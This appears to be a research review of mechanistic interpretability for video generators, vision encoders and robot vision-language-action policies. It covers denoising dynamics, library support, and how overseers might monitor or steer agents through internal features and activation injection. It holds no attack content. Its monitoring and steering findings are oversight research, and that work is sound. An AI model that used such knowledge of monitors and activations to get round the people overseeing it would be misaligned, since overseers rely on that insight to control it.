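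Cross-attention connects the video to the text, while self-attention has to make an object's positions agree between frames. Li and colleagues found that self-attention favours the same position in every frame, which they attribute to rotary position embeddings weakening attention between distant positions. In one failed video, the leading candidate for the ball's position in frame 14 was low at denoising step 2. By then the ball's position in frame 10 was settling high, and at step 3 a high position took the lead in frame 14 as well. In the finished video, the ball hung in the air.

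Weakening the effect of distance during the first five steps, without further training, raised the share of videos judged physically plausible from 29.5% to 39.9% on a standard test. This supports the explanation, but the change affects all self-attention heads, so the result does not show which ones cause the failure.

In CogVideoX, matching between frames strengthens through most of denoising. If CogVideoX settles its motion paths as early as Wan does, its best matches come after the paths are set and would mostly follow motion already in the latent.

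A model that generates implausible videos may still contain information about physics. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) ran the sampling process in reverse on real videos and trained linear probes on the model's activations. Probes on the smallest Wan model distinguished possible from impossible events with 81% accuracy, compared with 71% for V-JEPA 2 Large. Both figures are averages over all blocks, which puts V-JEPA 2 at a disadvantage if its early layers contain little of this information. Probes on the compressed latents reached only 50%, so the signal arises inside the transformer.

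### Do video generators solve puzzles across steps or across frames?

Some video generators can solve a maze by showing an object moving through it. In *Demystifying Video Reasoning*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue that the model works out the solution across denoising steps, not frame by frame as the chain-of-frames explanation holds. When they decoded the model's prediction of the finished video at each step, they often saw several routes or moves in early steps and only one in later steps. *VBVR-Pro* (2026) reports the same pattern in two other models.

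Wang and colleagues also injected noise into a version of Wan2.2 trained on visual puzzles. Replacing all frames with noise at one step lowered the model's score from 0.685 to below 0.3. Replacing one frame with noise at every step lowered it much less. The comparison is uneven because noise in every frame erases all the progress in the latent, while noise in one frame leaves the others intact. Any video diffusion model might show this difference, wherever its reasoning happens.

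Another experiment swapped the activations of a single layer between two runs with different objects. Swapping one middle layer, from about layer 15 to layer 35, at the first denoising step could reverse which object the model selected. Much of the decision can therefore happen within one denoising step, as information passes through the layers.

When Wan2.2 generates a video of a route through a maze, the starting noise largely determines the route, and later denoising steps rarely replace it. In *Video Models Reason Early*, Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky (2026) found that on small mazes, the pattern of movement in the model's prediction at step 5 of 40 was already 93% similar to the final one. When they added fresh noise to the prediction partway through and let the model continue, the new routes differed from the original by at most 25% on their measure, compared with 68% for videos that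 started from different noise.

In *Sketch, Don't Paint*, Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026) varied the number of steps instead. ThinkMorph, which draws a picture of a maze before answering, was 39.0% accurate with one step, 69.7% with eight and 72.2% with the full 49. Wan-R1, a video model trained on mazes, also mostly settled on its route within eight steps. On an easier task, avoiding traps, it solved 98.6% of cases with two steps and 100% with 50. The early steps contribute, but these tasks don't need many steps.

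The later steps also seem to correct few mistakes. Wang and colleagues describe cases of self-correction, but *VGI-Bench* (2026) compared decoded predictions from four models and found that fewer than 1% changed from wrong to correct in any interval. Between steps 10 and 20, 24.8% changed from one wrong solution to another.

Generating a solution in stages can still help with longer puzzles. Newman and colleagues raised accuracy on long mazes from 7% to 67% by screening early plans and joining several videos, each starting from the last frame of the one before. *ViDecide* (2026) trained models to generate frames in order, and these beat models that denoise all frames together on every multi-step benchmark tested. The ordered models could also control when generation stopped, which may explain part of their advantage. Neither result shows that a model which denoises all frames together already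 reasons from one frame to the next.

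## Why are these models less studied?

Researchers have neglected some of these models more than others. They have now trained SAEs and transcoders on diffusion transformers and published many studies of their attention heads. Video encoders have a handful of detailed studies, while Swin and similar hierarchical models have almost none. A good explanation has to account for both these differences and the general shortage of research.

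Researchers give several explanations based on differences between vision and language. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) points out that image patches are continuous rather than symbolic, that any patch can usually attend to any other, and that the relevant computations are hard to tie to meaningful units. *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* (Joseph, 2024), the post that introduced the Prisma toolkit, adds that vision has no standard dictionary. A language model's vocabulary has about 50,000 entries, whereas a yellow patch on a goldfinch might stand for "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal".

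These difficulties also affect plain ViTs, so they don't explain why ViT classifiers are better understood than Swin or V-JEPA 2. They do help explain why Ding and colleagues described mechanistic interpretability of ViTs as "still emerging" in October 2026.

### Missing labels

The lack of class logits does not by itself explain why some of these models are less studied. Direct attribution splits a class's logit into contributions from the model's components. V-JEPA 2 outputs only vectors, and a diffusion transformer outputs predicted noise, so neither has such a logit. Yet diffusion transformers have attracted far more work than Swin, ViViT and TimeSformer, which all predict labels but whose components few researchers have studied.

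Researchers can also supply a target themselves. Yang and colleagues trained a new probe after each ablation, and Mazur and colleagues traced a chosen feature instead of a label. Joseph applied a ViT's classification layer to every patch, although it is normally applied only to the class token. In a photograph of a cat sitting in a toilet, the layer classified the patches on the cat as "cat" and those on the toilet as "toilet".

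The same technique would suit Swin even better. Swin averages its 49 final tokens before applying a linear layer, so each class logit is exactly the average of 49 per-token logits. The lack of a class token is therefore a minor obstacle.

Missing labels probably affect what kind of research is done more than how much. Most studies of video encoders rely on probes, which work without an output to trace back from.

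### Changes to the residual sum

Swin's merges interrupt the residual stream, which makes several standard methods harder to apply. But VideoMAE and V-JEPA 2 keep the same tokens from the first block to the last, as a ViT does, and there is still little interpretability research on them. Even in Swin-T, half of the blocks are in the third stage, where the residual stream is an ordinary running sum, so researchers could train an SAE there without dealing with a merge.

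Researchers evidently do study awkward architectures when they have a strong reason to. The U-Nets in older image generators differ from a plain transformer more than Swin does, because they shrink their internal image in stages and then enlarge it again, with extra connections between the two halves. Yet Lin and colleagues described cross-attention in U-Nets as well studied for uses such as image editing, and others have trained SAEs on U-Nets.

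### Tokens, frames and denoising steps

Joseph and colleagues attribute the limited work on video to its higher dimensionality and its complexity over time, and Chereddy gives a similar reason. Joseph and colleagues say they studied encoders instead of video generators because a diffusion model spreads its computation over many denoising steps, which makes its representations harder to analyse. An encoder processes a clip once and produces one set of activations per layer.

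More tokens also make results harder to inspect by eye. Joseph's interactive viewer could show each attention head as a table of 50 by 50 weights when the image was split into 49 patches plus a class token. With the usual 16-pixel patches, the table grows to 197 by 197, which was too large for the viewer to display easily. A 16-frame clip in ViViT has more than 1,500 tokens.

Compute is not the main reason, however, because Swin needs relatively little and is still not among the best-studied models. Swin-T computes about 2.2 million attention weights per image across all its windows and heads, compared with 5.6 million in ViT-Base. Tracing features in FLUX.1 takes far more compute, but researchers have done it.

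Large experiments on video are also possible outside the big AI companies. Yang and colleagues at Tsinghua University ran 3,000 ablation trials on each of four encoders. Each trial used at least 900 videos, so ranking one encoder's heads once took at least 2.7 million passes through the encoder. Computing costs probably limit how deep a study can go more than whether anyone attempts it. For example, the transcoders for FLUX.1 cover only its early blocks.

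### Pairs of inputs

Activation patching needs matched pairs of inputs, which are harder to make for images than for sentences and harder still for video. Żukowska and colleagues note that adapting automatic circuit searches from language models is not straightforward because images are so different from text.

Text-to-image models largely avoid this problem because a researcher can keep the starting noise fixed and change the prompt from "An apple" to "A banana". This gives a pair of inputs as simple as any in language research. Researchers can also see what an intervention changed by looking at the generated images. Video encoders take no prompt, so researchers have relied on rendered scenes and on benchmarks such as IntPhys.

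This explanation fits the difference between diffusion transformers and video encoders better than cost does. It does not fit Swin, which takes the same photographs as a ViT. The inpainted images that Żukowska and colleagues used for ViT-Base would work for Swin without changes.

### What the libraries support

*DreamReader* (Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), which presents a toolkit for text-to-image models, names TransformerLens and nnsight as two of the most popular interpretability libraries. TransformerLens's documentation describes it as a library for "GPT-2 Style language models". In May 2026, its list of adapters, *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures package*, had more than 50 entries, including BERT and the audio model HuBERT but no separate vision encoder.

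The nnsight library can read and change activations in any model written in PyTorch, the most common framework for neural networks. It also includes a wrapper for Diffusers, Hugging Face's library of diffusion models. The table shows support by model type; a dash means the library isn't intended for that type.

| Library | ViT and CLIP | Video encoders | Swin and relatives | Diffusion transformers |
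|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens, May 2026 | Only inside vision-language models | None listed | None listed | None listed |
| nnterp, November 2025 | None tested | None tested | None tested | None tested |
| Prisma, April 2025 | Yes | ViViT and V-JEPA | None listed | None listed |
| nnsight, November 2026 | Any PyTorch model | Any PyTorch model | Any PyTorch model | Any PyTorch model, with a Diffusers wrapper |
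| DreamReader, March 2026 | – | – | – | Demonstrated only on U-Nets |

General access to a model's internals is less convenient than tested support for that model. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) describes how an update to Hugging Face's Transformers library changed the format in which some language models' layers return activations, causing silent errors in many experiments. The nnterp library guards against such errors by giving every model the same structure and testing it on loading. But that structure is one list of layers followed by an output layer that predicts words. Swin divides its blocks into stages and outputs image classes, so it does not fit without further work. Nnterp also does not yet support models without one-way attention, which Dumas leaves to future versions.

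*DreamReader* reports that tools for diffusion models are fragmented and often work only at fixed layers or denoising steps. This is a limitation because the best place to intervene can vary between pictures. In one demonstration, interventions were trained to add spectacles to pictures from SDXL-Turbo. For the lion Simba, the intervention worked in the blocks that shrink the internal image, while for Jack Sparrow it worked best in the blocks that enlarge it. Diffusion transformers also need separate software support because, as VeOmni's *Support New DiT Models* explains, models such as Wan and FLUX come from the Diffusers library, not Transformers.

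The lack of dedicated tools has slowed research on diffusion transformers but has not prevented it. Prisma supported two video encoders by April 2025, but few studies have examined their components. *Interpreto* (2025) lists ten libraries for mechanistic interpretability, none of which specializes in hierarchical models. Low demand can also explain why tools are missing. Joseph wrote in 2024 that Prisma would add models according to demand, so its lack of support for Swin may partly reflect how few people asked for it.

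### Language models and practical uses

TransformerLens's documentation gives a simple reason why nobody has tackled a given problem: "there aren't enough people". With so few people, researchers had to choose what to study, and they started with language models. Joseph began with ViTs because they are similar enough to language transformers for existing methods to carry over, and expected diffusion models to require a larger conceptual leap.

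Popularity and practical use also influence which models researchers study. Lin and colleagues surveyed three model families because they include most of the leading architectures in use. They left video out, and they presented the inner layers of diffusion transformers as an open problem for tasks such as model editing. Much of the later research has also had practical aims. Gan and colleagues used massive channels to improve detail, and Jung and colleagues used attention heads to transfer motion between videos.

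People who use Swin to classify medical images have less to gain from mechanistic interpretability. They mainly want higher accuracy or a heatmap that a doctor can check, and they can get either without knowing what each attention head does.

The uneven record therefore suggests that how much researchers study a model's internals has depended more on the practical benefits of changing them than on technical difficulty. Public weights make this research possible, but they cannot explain the pattern alone, since the weights of Swin and V-JEPA 2 are public too. This inference could easily be wrong, because it rests on three kinds of model that differ in many ways.

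The best argument against practical use as the explanation is that difficulty alone might explain why diffusion transformers have been studied more than video encoders. Diffusion transformers are easier to study in the ways that matter most. Prompts provide clean pairs of inputs to compare, the generated images show the effects of an intervention, and researchers could build on years of work with U-Nets. But difficulty still limits what researchers know about diffusion transformers. Despite many published studies, no one has traced a complete circuit through a large pretrained one.

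SAM 2 also counts against the idea that these models are less studied because they have less practical use. Its hierarchical encoder is used to outline and track objects in video, and understanding it better could make it faster or more reliable. Yet researchers have published no study of the encoder's heads or features. One possible reason is that they can make SAM 2 faster without such a study, as Zhang and colleagues did by sending background windows through a path that takes less computation.

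Difficulty is a less convincing explanation for Swin, which needs little compute and has labels and ready-made image pairs. Swin may instead be less studied because popular vision-language models use plain ViTs. LLaVA connects a language model to CLIP, and Gemma 3 uses SigLIP. Researchers who want to understand how those systems process images therefore have a direct reason to study plain ViTs, but not Swin.

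### Obstacles removed since 2025

Inpainting now provides image pairs for circuit searches in ViTs and CLIP, and Mazur and colleagues have shown that transcoders work in an MM-DiT.

Adding architectures to TransformerLens has also become easier. Developers used to have to rewrite every new architecture inside the library, which Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, calls the biggest problem with earlier versions. Since April 2026, an adapter can connect the library to the original Hugging Face model. Version 2.0 supported roughly two dozen model families, while version 3.0 supported 48 architectures at release. According to TransformerLens' *External Architecture Adapter Registration*, outside packages can now add adapters without changing the library. A researcher could therefore try to write one for Swin or VideoMAE, though Swin's merges and shifted windows would still need special treatment.

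Image generators now need less hardware to run. Hugging Face's *Bringing Nunchaku 4-bit Diffusion Inference to Diffusers* describes a model that stores each weight in four bits and produces a 1,024-by-1,024 image in about 1.7 seconds on an RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card. It uses about 12 GB of memory, half as much as the 16-bit version. These figures cover only generation, and an interpretability experiment may also have to store activations and compute gradients. Rounding the weights could also change the features, so researchers would need to repeat important tests on the original model.

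Lin and colleagues found no common benchmark for interpretability methods on multimodal models, so it is hard to tell whether a method works equally well on different architectures. Natural videos that differ in only one event are also still difficult to produce. A first patching experiment on Swin, however, could use existing images, labels and software. If researchers still do not attempt one, it will more likely be because they are not interested than because they lack the means.

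## Which of these mechanisms matter for multimodal agents?

Some vision-language models that operate computers use windowed attention to process screenshots. A robot can use a video encoder to predict the results of its actions, and many robot policies use a small diffusion transformer to generate movements. Technical reports show which designs exist, but not how widely people use them. The strongest commercial agents are closed, so outsiders cannot examine their vision encoders.

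### Text and buttons on a window border

Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba, can operate computers and phones. According to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), 28 of the 32 layers in its vision encoder use windowed attention, with windows of at most 112 by 112 pixels (8 by 8 patches). The 8th, 16th, 24th and 32nd layers attend over the whole image. The encoder keeps the same patches throughout, so it is a windowed ViT, not a hierarchical model like Swin. *A Distributed Framework for Privacy-Enhanced Vision Transformers on the Edge* (2025) describes the same split of 28 windowed layers and 4 global ones in SAM, the predecessor of SAM 2. Alibaba used SAM to help produce training data for locating objects.

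At full resolution, a screenshot of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels is divided into about 180 windows. A button 80 pixels wide and 30 high, placed at random, would cross at least one window border about 79% of the time. If a border splits the button's label, the two parts cannot exchange information in the first seven layers. An overseer would need to know whether later layers join them correctly, because an agent that reads "Don't save" as "save" will click the wrong button.

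A search found no study of text or buttons split across windows. There are also reasons to doubt that splitting causes many errors, since both the full-attention layers and the language model can join the parts. Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, offer another explanation for mistakes with fine detail. They fitted the error rates of 26 open models with the formula

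$$L = e_\infty + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{R^{\beta}},$$

where $N$ is the size of the language model, $R$ is the number of visual tokens and $e_\infty$ is the error that remains however large both become. For reading text, $e_\infty$ was close to zero in most kinds of image. Most such errors therefore seem to come from too few tokens or too small a language model. But the fits pool Qwen2.5-VL with models of other designs, so they cannot isolate the effect of windows.

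An easy, direct test would be to shift a screenshot in steps of 28 pixels, which keeps every patch intact but changes which words the window borders cut. If the errors move with the borders, activation patching could show which layer fails to join the parts of a cut word.

The problem may already be disappearing from this family of models. *Qwen-VL* (2023) tested window attention, found a higher training loss, and kept global attention. Qwen2.5-VL later adopted windows, but the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a switch to the SigLIP-2 encoder and doesn't mention windows. Qwen3-VL also sends features from three levels of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model, so studying only the encoder's final output would miss part of what the agent receives.

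### Predicted motion and contact

Assran and colleagues also trained an action-conditioned version of V-JEPA 2. Its predictor takes the current view and a possible sequence of robot actions, and forecasts the representation of the resulting view. A planner compares many sequences and chooses one whose forecast is close to the representation of a goal image. They used this method to make robot arms pick up and place objects.

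An overseer of this planner would need to understand how the predictor represents direction and contact. An error in direction could send the gripper past a cup, and an error about contact could make the planner expect the cup to move before the gripper has touched it. Contact may be the less reliable of the two, since the first V-JEPA was no better than untrained networks at judging collisions. The direction code that Joseph and colleagues found is in the encoder, and their steering changed only what a probe could read from it. To test whether the code affects a robot's actions, researchers could steer the encoder and check whether the planner chooses a different movement.

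An agent that accepts video may have no such code. Qwen2.5-VL combines two consecutive frames in each token, but in *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026) found no attention between frames in any of its encoder's 32 layers, so the language model has to make any comparison across more than two frames. When they asked 12 video-language models to name one of six camera movements, half scored no better than chance. In Qwen2.5-VL, probes for signals of this kind stayed near chance from the encoder to the end of the language model.

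### When does a robot's action become fixed?

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Many recent VLAs combine a vision-language model with an "action expert", a smaller transformer that generates a short series of movements, called a chunk, from noise. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) describes two of them. In Physical Intelligence's π0.5, the action expert has 300 million weights and shares attention with the vision-language model in every block. In NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, the action expert has 32 layers that alternate between cross-attention and self-attention, and only every fourth layer attends to the instruction.

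Each denoising step updates the chunk $a$ by

$$a_{m+1} = a_m + \frac{1}{M}\, f(a_m, m, c),$$

where $M$ is the number of steps, $f$ is the action expert and $c$ is the vision-language model's representation of the scene and instruction. According to *MambaAct* (2026), π0.5 and a smaller VLA called SmolVLA commonly use ten steps per chunk, and compute $c$ only once.

To stop a bad movement, an overseer needs to know at which of these steps it becomes fixed. A search found no study that measures this. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) generates actions with one large update and one refinement, which suggests that much of the movement can be determined early. But the method retrains the action expert to work this way, so the movement may become fixed later in the original ten-step model.

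Part of an action may even be settled before the first denoising step. *VLA-Rolling* (2026) treats the unused end of the previous chunk as a partly denoised action and refines it in fewer steps. If an object has moved, the robot might continue towards the object's old position. Researchers could test for this by swapping in the representation of a changed scene at different denoising steps and recording when the swap no longer changes the movement.

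### Replaying one task in another scene

Researchers have much more evidence about what VLAs represent. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first framework for steering VLAs through their internal representations, using directions for properties such as speed. In *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026) steered policies towards activations typical of successful attempts, which raised success rates in three VLAs.

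Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, replaced much larger parts of the computation. They recorded a policy's activations while it carried out task A, then wrote them into the same layers while the robot saw the scene for task B and received B's instruction. At each moment they compared the robot's action $a_t$ with its actions in normal runs of both tasks:

$$\Delta_t = \cos(a_t, a_t^A) - \cos(a_t, a_t^B).$$

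The override rate is the share of moments at which the action is closer to A, leaving out near ties.

| Policy | Episodes | Success at task B | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 2.6% | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 5.0% | 96.4% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 0.0% | 99.8% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 0.0% | 52.1% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 0.0% | 57.0% |

Random directions of the same size overrode the action only at chance level. For X-VLA, 60% of moments were near ties, so its rate describes only the other 40%. The injection kept SmolVLA and GR00T from ever completing task B, but often failed to redirect them to task A.

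Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment with π0.5 on a real robot arm. With injected activations, the arm carried out the recorded task in 26 of 26 attempts in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. It never carried out that task without injection, and did so in only one of 48 attempts with random directions. After they moved the object 10 to 15 cm, the arm went to the old position in all 50 attempts with injected activations.

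They conclude that the policy stores movements tied to fixed coordinates. The experiment does not establish this for π0.5, because the injection overwrote the last two of the 18 layers in its action expert at every action token. Almost no computation remains after these layers, so the arm would repeat the recorded movement regardless of how the policy had computed it. Without the injection, π0.5 did go to the moved object. Injecting into earlier layers and letting later ones read the new scene would be a better test.

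Their evidence about goals is stronger. With an empty instruction, π0.5's success rate on one set of simulated tasks was 6%. Replacing its vision-language model's activations with those from a run with the right instruction raised this to 80%. In four of five VLAs, a smaller edit at the instruction's positions restored the goal, while random edits and edits from the wrong task did not.

### Do robot policies follow their instructions?

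A policy can represent an instruction without following it. Using probes, Grant and colleagues identified the type of instruction with over 99% accuracy from the late layers of every VLA they probed. But when they told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 attempts. With no instruction, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 96% of attempts on tasks where the scene made the goal clear, and in 12% on tasks where it did not.

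Wulff and Cangelosi used activation patching to find where instructions affect the action experts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They sampled 10,000 moments from recorded robot demonstrations and changed the instruction in five ways, including using a synonym, reversing "left" and "right", and naming an object that was not in the scene. They then restored activations from the original run and measured how well the model predicted the demonstrated movement.

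Reversing the directions in the instruction had some of the largest effects in both models, mainly in early layers. Naming an absent object had little effect, which fits the finding that these policies often infer the goal from the scene. But the measure compares every prediction with the original demonstration, so it shows that the instruction influences the movement, not that the model would move right when told to. Wulff and Cangelosi also did not run the policies in a simulator or on a robot.

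Attribution patching is a faster method that uses gradients to estimate the effect of each patch. Its estimates correlated with the real effects at 0.946 in GR00T but only 0.089 in π0.5, so an overseer who relied on it could look at the wrong layers of π0.5.

### Features that move a robot

In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on three VLAs to find features with a stable meaning. They fixed a list of concepts in advance, such as "bowl grasped" and "gripper closing next", and kept a feature's name only if it remained at least 90% precise on new episodes. In OpenVLA, names remained valid for new starting positions and for a task absent from the SAE's training data. Single neurons and an SAE trained on an untrained copy of OpenVLA produced no valid names.

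They then forced single features to a high activation while the simulated robot was running. For 12 of 14 motion concepts in OpenVLA, this raised the share of steps in the named direction from at most 25% to at least 92%. Steering with random directions or other features barely changed the movement. These controls make this the best evidence so far that single features inside a VLA can direct a robot.

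In π0.5, the same intervention moved the robot the wrong way. Strengthening the feature for movement in the positive $x$ direction lowered the share of such movements from 36% to 6%, compared with 48% for random features. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to how π0.5 encodes its decisions, because directions found by supervised probes also have the opposite effect. An overseer who strengthened a feature named "move away from the person" could therefore send the arm towards the person, so each feature needs its own intervention test before being used for control.

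An SAE can also reconstruct activations well and still make the policy fail. When Grant and colleagues averaged π0.5's activations over its 50 action tokens before applying an SAE, the reconstruction explained more than 95% of the variance. Putting that reconstruction back into the model cut the success rate from 89.9% to 3.3%.

### Policies built on video generators

Some newer robot policies use a video diffusion transformer to predict the future scene as well as the action. Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*, studied why three of these policies fail when someone moves the camera, changes the gripper's starting position or adds noise to the images. They reduced activations from normal and disturbed runs to three dimensions and measured how well a flat boundary separated the two groups.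 The boundary separated them well in Cosmos-Policy and DiT4DiT for several disturbances, but poorly in LingBot-VA.

They first steered each policy by adding the average difference between normal and disturbed activations. They also built a controller that adjusts the push to the current activation. In simplified form, the push is

$$u = K\,(\beta^{*} - v^{\top} z)\, v ,$$

where $z$ is the activation in a small subspace, $v$ is the direction towards normal activations and $\beta^{*}$ is the desired strength along it. The controller chooses $K$ to correct the error without large changes. The table shows average success in simulation.

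| Policy | Disturbance | No steering | Fixed push | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Policy | Camera moved | 46.0% | 49.3% | 59.3% |
| | Gripper moved | 61.3% | 63.3% | 72.7% |
| | Image noise | 26.7% | 67.3% | 58.7% |
| DiT4DiT | Gripper moved | 65.7% | 65.8% | 71.7% |
| | Image noise | 15.6% | 43.3% | 48.9% |
| LingBot-VA | Camera moved | 48.0% | 41.0% | 51.0% |
| | Gripper moved | 72.0% | 72.0% | 75.0% |
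| | Image noise | 59.0% | 38.0% | 56.0% |

The gains against image noise in Cosmos-Policy and DiT4DiT are far larger than the statistical uncertainty. The gains against camera and gripper changes are smaller and less certain, with standard errors of about four points on most averages.

The poor results for LingBot-VA fit the prediction from its activations. They may also reflect an uneven test, because Hong and colleagues found no groups of similar tasks in LingBot-VA and reused the groups from Cosmos-Policy. The experiments did not include a comparison with random directions, although they did include another baseline, splitting the instruction into subtasks, which did not help. To apply the method, an engineer must know which disturbance to correct and have examples of it. The results do not show whether temporal heads cause these failures, because the analysis averaged activations over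 all tokens.

### Ranking the mechanisms

Two tests can set priorities: whether agents depend on a mechanism, and whether changing it has been shown to change what an agent does.

| Mechanism | Where agents use it | Result of intervening |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goals and planned movements in VLAs | π0.5, OpenVLA, GR00T | Changed behaviour in simulation and, for π0.5, on a real arm |
| 2. Features for camera, gripper and noise disturbances | Policies built on video generators | Raised success in two of three policies, in simulation |
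| 3. The step that fixes an action | π0.5, SmolVLA, GR00T | No study found |
| 4. Windowed attention | Qwen2.5-VL, SAM and SAM 2 | No study found |
| 5. The direction code in V-JEPA 2 | Planning robot movements | Changed a probe's reading, with no test on a robot |

Goals and planned movements rank first because they pass both tests, although the real-arm experiment used only one policy and one pair of tasks. The order of the last three is debatable. The step that fixes an action ranks above windowed attention because VLAs increasingly generate actions by denoising, whereas Qwen3-VL seems to have dropped windowed attention. V-JEPA 2's direction code is the best understood of the three but has the weakest evidence that an agent depends on it.

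### Should overseers watch language and actions instead?

The highest-ranked mechanisms mostly concern goals and actions, which suggests that explaining an agent's vision may not be the best use of effort. Even the position of a button on a screen can be read from the language model's internals. *GUI-AIMA* (2025) builds on evidence that attention in multimodal language models already helps locate the screen element an instruction refers to, and trains this attention directly.

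Some apparent failures of vision also begin in the language model, so a better account of the encoder would not explain them. Sethuraman and colleagues found cases where a probe could read the correct information from Qwen2.5-VL's vision encoder, but accuracy fell to chance in the late layers of the language model. When a user confidently asserted something false, the models' answers hardly depended on whether they were given the real video or random noise.

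Detecting a failure may not require named features either. In π0.5, Ahmed and colleagues' monitor used named features to separate failed from successful attempts and scored 0.991, where 1 is perfect. A monitor that used all activations without interpreting them scored 0.988. The named features did halve false alarms, from 6% to 3%. But when a language model used them to explain failures in OpenVLA, it identified the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases.

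The argument is weaker when the encoder never captures the relevant information. If an agent misreads a button, its written reasoning may be sensible and still lead to the wrong click. Robot policies such as π0.5 don't have to write out any reasoning, so an overseer has to watch either their activations or their movements. Movements can reveal a problem late. An alarm triggered by unusually long attempts went off 49 to 158 steps after a failure began, compared with 10 to 28 steps for Ahmed and colleagues' monitor.
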